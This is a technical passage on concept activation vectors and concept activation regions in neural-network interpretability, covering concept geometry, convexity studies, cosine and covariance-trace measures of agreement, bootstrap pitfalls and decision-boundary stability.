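A concept can occupy one region, be separable from the references by a flat boundary, or have one direction, and any of these conditions can hold without the others. Discussions of CAVs often treat the three as one condition.

The convex hull of a set of points is the smallest set that contains the points and every straight line between two of its members. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) proves that one flat boundary can separate a concept from everything else if and only if the convex hull of the concept's points doesn't intersect the convex hull of the remaining points, including that second hull's limit points. The concept's points don't have to be connected. Fabric and fences meet the criterion if their clouds are tight enough, because the line from (4, 0) to (0, 4) doesn't pass near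 the references around the origin.

The next table shows five arrangements of tight clouds. Where there are several reference clouds, they contribute equally to the average.

| Concept clouds | Reference clouds | One concept region? | Flat boundary possible? | Mean-difference CAVs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 0) | (0, 0) | yes | yes | (4, 0) |
| (4, 0) and (0, 4) | (0, 0) | no | yes | (4, 0) or (0, 4), cosine 0 |
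| (4, 0) and (8, 0) | (0, 0) | no | yes | (4, 0) or (8, 0), cosine 1 |
| (0, 0) | (−4, 0) and (4, 0) | yes | no | zero, no direction |
| (4, 0) and (0, 4) | (0, 0) and (4, 4) | no | no | (2, −2) or (−2, 2), cosine −1 |

If concept examples form clouds at (4, 0) and (8, 0), and two analysts each sample a different cloud, their CAVs point in exactly the same direction, but one decision boundary is 2 from the origin and the other is 4. Comparing only the CAVs would not detect that the two classifiers label some examples differently.

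A concept that lies between its references has one region but no usable direction. "Medium-sized" is an example if small and large objects lie on either side of it. The concept examples and the references have the same average, so any vector computed from a real sample is noise, and repeated samples will give unrelated directions. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* also covers this case. If several flat boundaries can be combined, they can separate the concept as long as its convex hull contains none of the other points. Here two boundaries are enough, one on each side.

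### Concept activation regions

The last row of the table is similar to an example from Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022), in *Concept Activation Regions*. They point out that existing methods assume a concept's examples lie in a fixed direction in activation space, and argue that a classifier can work without arranging them that way. Its final layer gives each class a linear score, so the boundary between any two classes is flat, and training pushes the network to make the classes linearly separable. But the training labels don't indicate which classes have stripes. If zebras are at (4, 0), tigers at (0, 4), lions at (0, 0) and cows at (4, 4), flat boundaries can separate the four classes, but no single flat boundary has both striped animals on one side and both plain ones on the other. An analyst who uses only zebras as concept examples gets the opposite vector to one who uses only tigers.

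Yet the network does distinguish striped animals from plain ones, in the sense that no cloud contains both. Crabbé and van der Schaar therefore replace linear separability with a weaker condition called concept smoothness. The activation space must split into a part where concept examples outnumber the others and a part where the others outnumber them, and two nearby points in a densely populated area must belong to the same part. The first part is the concept activation region (CAR), which may consist of several separate pieces.

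To find the region they use a kernel, a function κ(a, a′) that is large when two points are close and small when they are far apart. Their usual choice is the Gaussian kernel

κ(a, a′) = exp(−(γ‖a − a′‖)²)

where γ sets how fast closeness fades with distance. With N concept examples pᵢ and N other examples qᵢ, the concept density at a point a is

ρ(a) = (1/N) Σ κ(a, pᵢ) − (1/N) Σ κ(a, qᵢ)

In the fabric and fences example, with each cloud reduced to its centre and γ = 0.5, the density is ½(1 + e⁻⁸) − e⁻⁴ = 0.48 at (4, 0) and, by symmetry, at (0, 4). At the reference centre (0, 0) it is e⁻⁴ − 1 = −0.98. Both concept clouds get a positive value and the references get a negative one, without the concept clouds having to share a direction.

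The sign of ρ could serve as a classifier, but computing ρ for each new image requires every stored example. Crabbé and van der Schaar instead fit a support vector machine with the same kernel. Its score is Σ αᵢκ(a, pᵢ) − Σ βᵢκ(a, qᵢ) + c, where most of the weights αᵢ and βᵢ are usually zero, so only examples near the border affect the score. The CAR is the set of points where this score is positive.

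The ordinary concept vector is a special case. With the linear kernel κ(a, a′) = a·a′, the density is the dot product of a with the mean-difference CAV, the difference between the two averages. For other kernels, the gradient of ρ is a kind of local CAV that changes from point to point. In the fabric and fences example, it points almost exactly along the first axis at (3, 0) and along the second axis at (0, 3). A CAR therefore has no single direction to compare between runs, so a consistency test has to compare the regions, for example by checking which images each one contains.

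### Do regions describe concepts better than vectors?

Crabbé and van der Schaar compared the two kinds of classifier on three tasks:

- Handwritten digits, with four concepts such as "loop" and "vertical line".
- Single heartbeats from electrocardiograms, with four kinds of abnormal beat as concepts.
- Photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 visual attributes as concepts, such as the colour of the wings.

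For each concept they drew 200 examples with the concept and 200 without it from the network's training data, fitted both classifiers in several layers, and measured accuracy on a balanced set of 100 test examples. For digits and heartbeats they repeated this ten times with new samples. The region classifiers were substantially more accurate, and the gap was largest in the deepest layers.

That lead may partly reflect how small the layers were. The deepest layers in the digit network have 10 and 5 units, and the deepest in the heartbeat network has 32. Crabbé and van der Schaar explain that flat boundaries separate examples more easily in spaces with many dimensions, and analysts usually fit CAVs in layers with hundreds of units or more. When they repeated the bird experiment with ResNet-50, whose last hidden layer is much wider, the region classifiers were 89% accurate and the linear ones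 87%, each with an uncertainty of 1 point. The linear classifiers may also have been weaker than necessary, since Crabbé and van der Schaar fitted them by stochastic gradient descent with mostly default settings.

The choice of concepts matters too. "Loop" covers digits such as 0, 6, 8 and 9, which the network has to tell apart, so their activations probably form separate clouds in the deep layers. Even a clear advantage for the kernel classifier wouldn't show that there are several regions, because a flat boundary can also fail to separate a single curved region from the other activations.

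Their other comparison overstates the advantage of regions. They define a TCAR score as the share of a class's images whose activations fall inside the concept's region, and compare it and the TCAV score with the true share of the class's images that show the concept. Across pairs of classes and concepts, TCAR's correlation with the true share was 1.00 for digits, 0.99 for heartbeats and 0.86 for birds, while TCAV's was 0.60, 0.74 and 0.52. TCAR is the share of images that a concept classifier labels as showing the concept, so if the classifier is accurate, TCAR is close to a direct estimate of the true share. TCAV instead measures the concept's influence on the prediction. If a network detected yellow wings in every bird of a species but didn't use them to predict the species, a high TCAR score and a TCAV score near 0.5 would both be correct.

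For some concepts a flat boundary is enough. In a network that predicts deaths from prostate cancer, Crabbé and van der Schaar used a linear kernel for five cancer grades and reached 90–100% accuracy on test patients, in a layer with 100 units. Tětková, Scheidt and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Graphs for Empirical Concept Retrieval*, fitted classifiers with flat and curved boundaries to concepts such as "bicycle", "cat" and "sheep", usually with 200 concept examples from Wikimedia Commons and as many random ones. The two kinds had similar accuracy, and in the later layers they gave the same label to more than 80% of the examples. This suggests that many everyday concepts don't need a curved boundary, although the two kinds can still differ on up to a fifth of the examples and so aren't interchangeable for every purpose.

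### The shape of regions in trained networks

Handwritten 2s illustrate how one category can occupy two regions. In *Towards deep learning with segregated dendrites*, a two-dimensional t-SNE map of the test images shows one cluster of 2s with a loop and another of 2s without, with a cluster of 7s between them. The map can't serve as a test, because it describes the input rather than a hidden layer and t-SNE doesn't preserve distances faithfully.

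The most direct tests concern convexity. A region is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it, which rules out gaps. Tětková, Brüsch and colleagues (2023), in *On convex decision regions in deep network representations*, measure it in two ways:

- For Euclidean convexity, they take pairs of inputs that the network assigns to the same class, place ten evenly spaced points on the line between their activations, and run each point through the rest of the network. The score is the share of points that the network still assigns to the class.
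- For graph convexity, they link each input to its ten nearest neighbours in activation space and find the shortest path between two members of a class. The score is the share of intermediate steps on the path that belong to the same class, or 0 if no path exists.

They computed both scores for networks that process images, sound, text, wrist movements and blood cells. The scores were well above what random labels would give, and they generally rose when the researchers trained the networks further on the specific classes. *Nature Communications* published the work in 2025. Lars Kai Hansen, who led the work, calls convexity "surprisingly common in deep networks" in Jensen (2025), *Peeking inside AI brains machines learn like us*.

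This is encouraging but indirect evidence for the one-region assumption. The Euclidean score measures the region where the network gives a certain answer, which can be much larger than the area where the examples lie. For example, the half-and-half classifier for fabric and fences labels everything beyond the line a₁ + a₂ = 2 as striped, and that half-plane is convex even though it contains two separate clouds of examples. In a network's last layer, the Euclidean score is always perfect because the points where one linear score is higher than all the others form a convex set.

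The graph score is more sensitive to gaps. If fabric and fences had no links between them, every pair with one image from each would score 0, and the average would be about 0.5. Tětková, Brüsch and colleagues report that graph convexity in the last layer was below 100%, sometimes well below, even though Euclidean convexity was guaranteed there. Some classes may really consist of separate clusters, but the score also drops when the examples are too sparse to form a connected graph. The ImageNet test had only 50 images per class, so its result doesn't establish which explanation is right.

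These tests also used the classes that the networks were predicting, and training a network to predict a class tends to group that class's members together. *Topology Applied to Machine Learning*, a review, describes experiments by Naitzat and colleagues in which the shape of a dataset became simpler as it passed through the layers of a classifier. Training doesn't group examples of a user's concept, such as "striped", in this way unless the concept happens to follow the classes. Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues (2025), in *Connecting Concept Convexity and Human-Machine Alignment in Deep Neural Networks*, found that convexity in vision transformers correlates with how well the networks match human behavioural data. If that extends to concepts outside the training labels, the ones people find natural might be more likely to form a single region, but such a correlation is weak evidence about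 any particular concept.

*You Can't Have It Both Ways* (2026) recorded activations from one layer of Stable Diffusion for ten words, including "horse", "pony", "truck" and "castle", each placed in the same 50 prompts. The activations for each word formed a concentrated cluster. Since the prompts differed only in that one word, the test left out most of the variety in a collection of photographs, and that variety might split a cluster in two.

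In *Knowledge Graphs for Empirical Concept Retrieval*, Tětková, Scheidt and colleagues fitted separate CAVs for dozens of kinds of sport, fruit and motor vehicle, and compared them within each group. In the image network data2vec, the average cosine similarity was 0.43 for motor vehicles, 0.39 for fruit and 0.22 for sport, against 0.09 for unrelated pairs. Part of the distance from 1 is sampling noise, because CAVs for the three main concepts reached only 0.71–0.75 when the random references changed. The low figure for sport could come from gaps between the sports or from one wide region. In either case, an analyst who illustrates "sport" with gymnastics and another who uses cycling should expect their vectors to have little in common.

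## Measuring agreement in direction

The mean pairwise cosine similarity and the trace of the covariance matrix both summarise how closely a set of CAVs agrees in direction. They carry the same information for vectors of length 1, but can differ when the lengths vary. Both are hard to interpret without a baseline.

### Mean pairwise cosine and covariance trace

Suppose an analyst fits one concept k times and gets the vectors v₁, …, vₖ. Mikriukov and colleagues average the cosine similarity over every pair of runs:

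c̄ = [2 / (k(k − 1))] × Σ cos(vᵢ, vⱼ), summed over all pairs with j < i

Their 15 runs give 105 pairs. Each vector belongs to 14 of those pairs, so the 105 cosines aren't independent, and dividing their spread by √105 would give too small a margin of error. Repeating the whole set of runs gives a better estimate. Wenkmann and Garreau do this for the trace by fitting 50 CAVs, computing the trace, and repeating the procedure ten times to see how much it varies.

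The mean pairwise cosine can hide clusters of CAVs. If five of ten CAVs point exactly towards striped fabric and the other five towards fences, and the two directions are at right angles, then 20 of the 45 pairs have a cosine of 1 and 25 have a cosine of 0. The mean is 0.44. Ten CAVs scattered by sampling noise can have the same mean. More images would reduce that scatter, but they would not bring the fabric and fence clusters together. The individual cosines distinguish the two cases, so they are worth reporting along with the mean.

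Wenkmann and Garreau measure variability by the trace of the covariance matrix, which is the variance of each coordinate across runs, added up over all coordinates. With v̄ for the average vector, the usual unbiased estimate from k runs is

trace = [1 / (k − 1)] × Σ ‖vᵢ − v̄‖²

This is zero only if all the vectors are identical. If every vector has length 1, the sum equals k − k‖v̄‖². The term ‖v̄‖² is the average of all k² dot products between the vectors. Of these, k are a vector with itself and equal 1, and the other k(k − 1) average c̄, so

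‖v̄‖² = (1 + (k − 1)c̄) / k

Substituting this gives a sum of (k − 1)(1 − c̄), and therefore

trace = 1 − c̄

For example, the CAVs (0.6, 0.8), (0.28, 0.96) and (0.8, 0.6) have pairwise cosines of 0.936, 0.96 and 0.8, with a mean of 0.899. The variances of their two coordinates are 0.0688 and 0.0325, so the trace is 0.101. Software that divides by k instead of k − 1, as NumPy does by default, gives a trace that is too low, by about 7% for 15 runs.

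Without scaling, the trace depends on the vectors' lengths as well as their directions. The weight vectors (3, 4) and (6, 8) point in the same direction, so their cosine is 1, but their trace is 12.5. Doubling every vector in a set multiplies the trace by four. Wenkmann and Garreau's definition uses the fitted weights, whose size depends on the settings. On a dataset of incomes, they found that normalising the activations before fitting changed the trace and that a stronger penalty on large weights lowered it. A stronger penalty shortens the weight vectors, which lowers an unscaled trace even if the angles between them stay the same. To compare directions across layers or settings, an analyst should first scale the vectors to length 1.

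Some studies add a principal component analysis, which finds the axis that captures the largest share of the vectors' total squared length. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, points out that if all pairs of the k vectors have about the same cosine, with mean c̄, this share is (1 + (k − 1)c̄) / k. The formula matched the measured share to within 0.01 in three sets of six vectors, so a large first component just reflects a high mean cosine and isn't separate evidence of agreement.

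### Baselines for a cosine

Two independent random directions in d dimensions have an average cosine of 0, with a standard deviation of 1/√d. If we rotate the space so that the first unit vector is (1, 0, …, 0), the cosine is the first coordinate of the second. The squares of the second vector's d coordinates add up to 1, so by symmetry each averages 1/d.

The cosine between two random directions has a standard deviation of 0.022 for d = 2,048 and 0.003 for the 100,352 coordinates of a flattened convolutional layer. In a layer with only five units, the standard deviation is 0.45, so a cosine of 0.5 could easily arise by chance.

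In a wide layer, almost any real relationship between two directions gives a cosine above the chance baseline. Reblitz-Richardson computed directions for six moral concepts from two separately written collections of text. In a layer with 4,096 coordinates, the two directions for the same concept had cosines between 0.07 and 0.21. The chance standard deviation is 0.016, so even 0.07 is more than four standard deviations from zero. But a cosine of 0.07 is an angle of 86 degrees, which is too wide to treat the two vectors as interchangeable.

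The random-direction baseline is also too low, because it assumes that activations vary equally in every direction. Suppose that 10 of 2,048 coordinates have a variance of 100 and the others have a variance of 1. Sampling noise then falls mostly along those ten, and two vectors made of nothing but noise will line up more often. Their cosine has a standard deviation of about

√(Σλᵢ²) / Σλᵢ = √102,038 / 3,038 = 0.105

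where λᵢ is the variance of coordinate i. This is nearly five times the 0.022 for random directions.

CAVs fitted to random images give a fairer baseline, because they come from the same layer and fitting procedure as the real ones. The analyst replaces the concept examples with an equal number of random images, keeps every other setting the same, fits as many runs as for the real concept, and computes the mean pairwise cosine between the resulting CAVs.

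The baseline should also share images between runs the same way the real test does. If each run uses its own random images for both the concept set and the reference set, the cosines average about zero. If the runs share one reference set of the same size as the concept set, mean-difference CAVs fitted to random images have an average cosine of about 0.5, because half of the noise in each vector is shared. An analyst who reuses references and compares the result with zero would find agreement for any concept.

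Shared references can also make different concepts look alike. Reblitz-Richardson fitted directions for six unrelated properties of text, such as tense, sentiment and topic. The mean cosine between the six directions was 0.013 when each property had its own neutral sentences, matched to its examples, and 0.53 when all six shared one pool of 40 neutral sentences. Reblitz-Richardson attributes the increase to a general contrast between marked and neutral text that all six directions pick up. Sampling error in the 40 shared sentences may also account for some of it. Cosines between different concepts are therefore a useful second baseline. If two "striped" vectors resemble each other no more than a "striped" vector resembles a "dotted" one, their similarity comes from something that textures share or from the references.

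### An example in 2,000 dimensions

Even when both clouds are ideal, CAVs can classify almost perfectly and still point in quite different directions. Suppose a layer has d = 2,000 coordinates, each with variance 1 in both the concept cloud and the reference cloud, and the clouds' centres are D = 10 apart. The analyst computes mean-difference CAVs from n concept examples and n references.

The average of n examples has a variance of 1/n in each coordinate, or 2,000/n over all coordinates. Subtracting one average from the other adds their variances, so the summed sampling variance of the CAV is

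T = 2,000/n + 2,000/n = 4,000/n

The true difference between the centres has squared length D² = 100. As in the earlier example with 50 concept images and 200 references, errors from disjoint sets are nearly perpendicular, so the dot product of two CAVs is about D² and the squared length of each is about D² + T. The expected cosine is therefore about

D² / (D² + T)

| Examples per side | T | Cosine between disjoint sets | Cosine with the true direction | Accuracy on new images |
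|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 80 | 0.56 | 0.75 | about 99.99% |
| 200 | 20 | 0.83 | 0.91 | over 99.999% |
| 1,000 | 4 | 0.96 | 0.98 | over 99.9999% |

With 50 examples on each side, two CAVs are 56 degrees apart. Yet each classifier, with its boundary halfway between the two sample averages, makes only about one mistake in 10,000 new images. The CAV has a length of √180 = 13.4, and an average new image lies D²/2 divided by this length, or 3.7 standard deviations, on the correct side of the boundary. The CAV's error is spread over 2,000 dimensions, and the noise in a new image mostly cancels out along them. Accuracy on a test set of 1,000 images would usually be perfect in all three rows, so the analyst can't use it to judge whether the direction is stable.

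The cosine between a CAV and the true direction, which is the direction that unlimited examples of the same kind would give, is D / √(D² + T). This is the square root of the cosine between CAVs from disjoint sets, so an analyst can estimate how close a CAV is to the true direction without knowing that direction. For example, if CAVs from disjoint sets have a cosine of 0.56, each has a cosine of about 0.75 (√0.56) with the true direction.

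This estimate fails if the sets share images. Suppose both CAVs use the same 50 references. Half of T is then common to both, so the dot product rises to 100 + 40 = 140, and the cosine between the CAVs rises from 0.56 to 140/180 = 0.78. The estimate would then be the square root of 0.78, or 0.88, although each CAV's cosine with the true direction is still 0.75.

A limited pool of references has a similar but milder effect. Wenkmann and Garreau sample up to 300 references at a time, with replacement, from a pool of 1,000 images. If the pool is a random sample of a much larger collection, about 23% of the squared error in the reference average comes from the pool when 300 references are used. All runs share that part of the error, so the trace doesn't measure it.

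For mean-difference CAVs, one example set is enough to predict the cosine. Wenkmann and Garreau prove that if the concept images stay fixed, the trace is the summed variance of the reference activations divided by the number of references. Adding the corresponding term for the concept images gives T. Since the squared length of the CAV averages D² + T, the predicted cosine between disjoint sets of this size is

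(‖w‖² − T) / ‖w‖²

In the example with 50 images a side, this is (180 − 80) / 180 = 0.56, and calculating it doesn't require a second set. The unscaled trace of 80 doesn't by itself show whether the direction has settled, but dividing it by the squared length, 180, gives 0.44. This equals 1 − 0.56, so the two measures of agreement also match here.

### Why no threshold is universal

A cosine of 0.8 can indicate strong or weak agreement, depending on the number of dimensions. In a layer with five units, it is less than two standard deviations above chance, while in the 2,000-dimensional example, reaching it would take about 160 images per side. The cosine also depends on how the runs share images, so a threshold from one study does not carry over to another with a different design.

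A better way to set a threshold is to consider how the vector will be used. TCAV uses the sign of each image's directional derivative, so the relevant measure is how often two CAVs give opposite signs for the same image. If the gradients pointed in random directions, two CAVs at an angle of φ degrees would disagree on φ/180 of the images. A cosine of 0.56 would mean 31% disagreement, 0.83 would mean 19%, and even 0.96 would mean 9%. But images of one class often have similar gradients, so the actual share can be far lower or higher. The analyst can measure it directly by computing the derivatives with both CAVs and counting the images whose derivative changes sign.

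The gradient also adds some instability. Mikriukov and colleagues kept the CAV fixed and compared ordinary gradients with gradients averaged over 50 slightly noisy copies of each image, a technique called SmoothGrad. For full-size CAVs in the first layer they examined in ResNet-50, the derivative kept its sign in 90% of 1,500 cases, and its size changed by 31% on average. In the deepest layer, the sign never changed. So even if CAVs agreed perfectly, about one sign in ten in that first layer would still depend on how the analyst computes the gradient.

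### Six image networks

Mikriukov and colleagues (2023) made the broadest set of cosine measurements covered here. They tested three image classifiers (ResNet-50, SqueezeNet and EfficientNet-B0) and three object detectors (YOLOv5, Faster R-CNN and SSD), which locate objects in a picture as well as naming them. They fitted CAVs in seven layers of each classifier and ten layers of each detector.

For the detectors, the researchers replaced stripes, zigzags and dots with parts of the body. They used an automatic method to find recurring patterns in photographs of people, inspected 30 of the patterns, and kept three that matched "legs", "head" and "torso". They saved 100 image patches for each and pasted one to five at a time onto random noise. These artificial pictures lack most of the variation of real backgrounds, so CAVs from ordinary photographs would probably agree less.

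Mikriukov and colleagues don't say whether they redrew the 80 training images for each of the 15 runs. If they did, and the draws came from the same 100 images, any two runs would share most of their training images. Either way, the cosines are probably higher than they would be with disjoint sets.

The study mainly compares CAVs that cover different amounts of a layer. A 3D-CAV uses the layer's whole block of activations. A 2D-CAV averages the activations over channels, as described earlier, and a 1D-CAV averages them over all positions, leaving one number per channel. The next table gives the lowest and highest values across layers for one detector and one classifier.

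| Network | CAV | Mean pairwise cosine | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSD | 1D | 0.916–0.972 | 0.666–0.962 |
| SSD | 2D | 0.549–0.923 | 0.406–0.652 |
| SSD | 3D | 0.244–0.844 | 0.556–0.891 |
| ResNet-50 | 1D | 0.869–0.969 | 0.668–0.983 |
| ResNet-50 | 2D | 0.839–0.976 | 0.356–0.598 |
| ResNet-50 | 3D | 0.624–0.749 | 0.72–0.99 |

YOLOv5 shows the same gap between 1D and 3D. Its 1D-CAVs had cosines of 0.859–0.980, against 0.346–0.707 for 3D.

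Mikriukov and colleagues suggest that 3D-CAVs agree less because they have many parameters and few training images. The formula from the 2,000-dimensional example is consistent with this explanation. If a concept shifted the activations equally at each of 14 × 14 positions, and the noise at each position were independent, averaging over positions would keep the shift and divide the noise variance by 196. Neighbouring positions in a real layer have similar noise, so the actual reduction is smaller, but it can still be large. In the first YOLOv5 layer, the cosine of 0.346 for 3D-CAVs corresponds to a T of about 1.9 times D², and the cosine of 0.977 for 1D-CAVs corresponds to about 0.02 times D². These conversions are rough because the study fitted linear classifiers instead of using mean differences, and its runs may have shared images.

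On this evidence, Mikriukov and colleagues recommend 1D-CAVs as the default, which seems right when the location of a concept doesn't matter. A 1D-CAV can't use the fact that sky is usually at the top of a picture. In ResNet-50, averaging over positions also made classification slightly less accurate, with the 1D-CAVs scoring below the 3D-CAVs in every layer.

The study's stability score multiplies cosine similarity by F1 score, so very different vectors can score about the same. In the deepest ResNet-50 layer, the 2D-CAVs were consistent but inaccurate, with a cosine of 0.976 and an F1 score of 0.423, and their stability score was 0.413. In the fourth SSD layer, the 3D-CAVs separated the concepts fairly well, with an F1 score of 0.738, but were about 57 degrees apart (a cosine of 0.547), and their stability score was 0.404.

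Two layers of the same network can also have nearly equal products. For 3D-CAVs in EfficientNet-B0, the third layer has a cosine of 0.770 and an F1 score of 0.836, while the fifth has 0.668 and 0.960, giving products of 0.643 and 0.641. The third layer is the better choice for steering the network, and the fifth is better if the only goal is to label images. Reporting the cosine and F1 score separately takes no extra work and lets readers choose the layer that suits their purpose.

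Mikriukov and colleagues also repeated the test with 20, 40 and 60 training images per concept. More images helped, but in most cases 80 gave only slightly better results than 40 or 60. They advise using at least 40 to 60 images in one place and at least 60 in their conclusion. Both recommendations are based on the product, which can level off because the F1 score has stopped rising. In the 2,000-dimensional example, going from 40 to 80 images per class raises the cosine from 0.50 to 0.67, while accuracy barely changes. The advice is safest for 1D-CAVs, whose cosines were already high.

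### Bootstrap checks

An analyst with too few examples for several disjoint sets often uses the bootstrap instead. The analyst draws a new set of the same size from the existing examples, with replacement, fits the vector again, and repeats this many times. Each resample repeats some examples and omits others, which imitates the variation between real samples.

Reblitz-Richardson used this check in August 2026 on OLMo-2 1B, a small open language model, fitting linear classifiers for six moral concepts, including care, fairness and loyalty. Each concept had 32 training pairs, each pairing a sentence with moral content with a similar sentence without it. The activation space has 2,048 dimensions, so each classifier had 2,049 parameters to fit from 64 sentences.

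For each concept and layer, Reblitz-Richardson resampled the 32 pairs 200 times and computed the cosine between each new vector and the vector from the full set. Vectors with an average cosine above 0.8 counted as stable. The averages were mostly between 0.74 and 0.80 in the first six of the 16 layers and above 0.8 in the remaining ten, with one exception at 0.792. Accuracy was 87.5% or higher everywhere and often 100%, so it barely reflected this difference between early and late layers. In the larger OLMo-2 7B, 110 of 192 combinations of concept and layer were stable, and the others averaged between 0.72 and 0.80.

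These numbers look better than they are, because every resample reuses the data behind the vector it is compared with. Take a mean-difference vector with true squared length D² and sampling variance T. The resampled vector contains the original vector, error included, plus a new error of about the same size. The dot product of the two is about D² + T, and their squared lengths are about D² + T and D² + 2T. The bootstrap cosine is therefore about

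b = √((D² + T) / (D² + 2T))

With no concept, D is 0 but the bootstrap cosine b is still √½ ≈ 0.71, so a value of 0.8 is only about 0.09 above the minimum. If c is the cosine between vectors from disjoint example sets of the same size, then b = 1/√(2 − c), or equivalently c = 2 − 1/b².

| Bootstrap cosine b | Implied cosine c between disjoint sets |
|---|---|
| 0.71 | 0 |
| 0.74 | 0.17 |
| 0.80 | 0.44 |
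| 0.85 | 0.62 |
| 0.90 | 0.77 |
| 0.95 | 0.89 |

A vector that just passes the 0.8 threshold would have a cosine of only 0.44 with a vector from new data, an angle of 64 degrees. The 2,000-dimensional example with 50 images per side would pass, with a value of 0.83.

The conversion is only approximate for Reblitz-Richardson's results, because the study trained its classifiers iteratively instead of subtracting averages, which may change the noise floor. The analyst can measure the floor by swapping the two labels in a random half of the pairs and running the same bootstrap, since the swap removes the concept and leaves everything else unchanged.

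In the same study, Reblitz-Richardson lowered the required cosine from 0.8 to 0.7 for 15 kinds of moral dilemma because each had only 16 training pairs, and 239 of 240 vectors passed. For mean-difference vectors, pure noise would also pass at 0.7. Fewer examples make a direction less certain, and the report should show the lower cosine that results, but this is a poor reason to lower the threshold. Comparing layers is more informative than either threshold, because the sample size and procedure were the same for every layer.

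Splitting the examples in half avoids the shared data. The analyst divides both the concept examples and the references at random, fits one CAV to each half, and averages the cosine h over several splits. Each half has twice the sampling variance of the full set, so h is too low as an estimate for the full set. For mean-difference CAVs the correction is

c = 2h / (1 + h)

which psychologists know as the Spearman–Brown formula for the reliability of a test. With 50 images a side in the 2,000-dimensional example, each half has 25, T is 160, and h is 100/260 = 0.38. The correction gives 0.56, the same cosine that two disjoint sets of 50 would give.

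## Measuring whether the decision boundary stays in place

Two runs can produce the same CAV but different decision boundaries, because the boundary's position also depends on the intercept b. Comparing raw intercepts across runs is misleading, because b changes with the length of w and with the choice of origin.

Intercepts can't be compared directly, because the boundary's distance from the origin also depends on the length of w, which, as noted earlier, varies with the fitting settings. The classifiers with w = (3, 4), b = −10 and w = (6, 8), b = −20 have the same boundary, although their intercepts differ by 10. An intercept of −10 puts the boundary 2 from the origin when w = (3, 4) and 10 from it when w = (0.6, 0.8). Sun, Cheng and Liu (2017), in *Stability Enhanced Large-Margin Classifier Selection*, make the same objection to an older measure of stability that compares classifiers'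 scores directly, since rescaling the coefficients changes the result.

The intercept depends on the origin, which many analysts move by subtracting an average from the activations before fitting. Moving the origin to a point c changes the intercept from b to b + w·c but leaves the boundary in place. For w = (3, 4) and b = −10, moving the origin to (4, 2) changes the intercept from −10 to 10. In their proofs, Wenkmann and Garreau put the origin at the average activation of the concept images, so their intercept is the classifier's score at that average.

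### Signed distance from a fixed point

A better measure is the signed distance of the boundary from a fixed reference point r:

s = (w·r + b) / ‖w‖

A negative s means that r is on the reference side. Doubling both w and b leaves s unchanged, and so does moving the origin, because r moves with it. Rescaling individual coordinates does change s, so if some runs use standardised activations and others don't, the analyst has to convert w and b back to the original coordinates before computing s.

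The point r should be near the data. Suppose the reference images are centred at (0, 20) and the boundary is the vertical line through (2, 20), so it is 2 from both the origin and the reference centre. If a second run tilts the boundary by 6 degrees around (2, 20), its distance from the origin doubles to about 4, but its distance from the reference centre stays at about 2 because the boundary has hardly moved near the images.

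The average activation of reference images that no run used for fitting is a good choice for r. A run's own training average would overstate the distance to the boundary, because the CAV contains the sampling errors of the images it was fitted to. In the earlier example with 2,000 dimensions and 50 images per side, the mean-difference CAV has a length of 13.4 and the boundary is halfway between the two training averages, so each training average is 6.7 from the boundary. New images are only 3.7 from it on average.

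The standard deviation of s over runs shows how much the boundary moves at r. It is easiest to interpret relative to the spread of the images along the CAV, because a shift of 0.5 matters if the spread is 1 but hardly matters if it is 20. In the 2,000-dimensional example, the spread is 1 and s varies by only about 0.1 from run to run, even though the CAVs are 56 degrees apart.

A single distance can't detect a tilt around r, as the fabric-only and fences-only classifiers showed. For any image with activations a, the difference between two runs has two parts:

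s₁(a) − s₂(a) = [s₁(r) − s₂(r)] + (v₁ − v₂)·(a − r)

where s(a) is the signed distance of a from the boundary and v₁ and v₂ are the CAVs at length 1. The first part is the shift at r, and the second comes from the difference in direction. In the 2,000-dimensional example, the second part has a standard deviation of √(2 − 2 × 0.56) = 0.94 across images of one kind. Since these images are 3.7 from the boundary on average, few of them change sides.

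Boundary stability has to be measured separately from accuracy. Sun and colleagues observed that the classifier with the lowest estimated error sometimes had an unstable boundary when the training sample changed slightly. They therefore recommend first dropping the classifiers with significantly higher error, then choosing the one with the most stable boundary of the rest.

### Label agreement

The most direct measure is the share of held-out images that two classifiers label the same way. It needs no reference point or scaling, and it also works for concept activation regions, which have no single direction. *Stabilized Nearest Neighbor Classifier and Its Statistical Properties* (2014) treats disagreement between two classifiers' labels as a distance between the classifiers and uses it to define the instability of a fitting procedure.

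The result depends heavily on which images the analyst uses. The fabric-only and fences-only classifiers agree on about 96% of reference images, because both label nearly all of them "not striped", but they agree on only about 4% of striped images. Their overall agreement is therefore 87% on a test set with ten reference images per striped image and 50% on a balanced set. Reporting agreement separately for concept images and reference images prevents their proportions from affecting the result.

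Classifiers can also agree closely even when their CAVs point in different directions. In the 2,000-dimensional example, two classifiers agree on at least 99.98% of images despite the angle between their CAVs. That much agreement is enough for labelling but not for steering. Agreement doesn't measure whether the labels are right, and when it is low, it doesn't distinguish a boundary that shifted from one that tilted.

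### How class balance moves the boundary

In the earlier formula for logistic regression, class balance moves the boundary but not the direction, and this can have a large effect on the labels. Suppose the centres of the concept and reference clouds are 4 apart, and both clouds have a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. With the reference centre as the origin, logistic regression on plenty of data gives a w of length 4. If the classes are the same size, the intercept is −8 and the boundary is 8/4 = 2.0 from the reference centre. The classifier then labels 97.7% of concept images correctly, which is its recall.

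With ten times more references than concept images, the boundary moves 2.3/4 = 0.58 towards the concept images, and recall falls to 92.3%.

| References per concept image | Intercept | Boundary's distance from reference centre | Recall | References labelled as the concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −8.0 | 2.00 | 97.7% | 2.3% |
| 10 | −10.3 | 2.58 | 92.3% | 0.5% |
| 100 | −12.6 | 3.15 | 80.2% | 0.08% |
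| 1,000 | −14.9 | 3.73 | 60.8% | 0.01% |

The cosine similarity between any two of these classifiers is 1. Overall accuracy doesn't reveal the problem either, because with 1,000 reference images per concept image, a classifier that never detects the concept is 99.9% accurate on data with the same balance.

The shift reduces errors when the training ratio matches how often the concept actually occurs. If one image in eleven shows the concept, a boundary at 2.58 makes about half as many errors as one at 2.0. But in most CAV work the ratio only reflects how many images the analyst happened to collect. Glasserman and Li (2021) point out in *Linear Classifiers Under Infinite Imbalance* that changing the threshold can cancel the effect.

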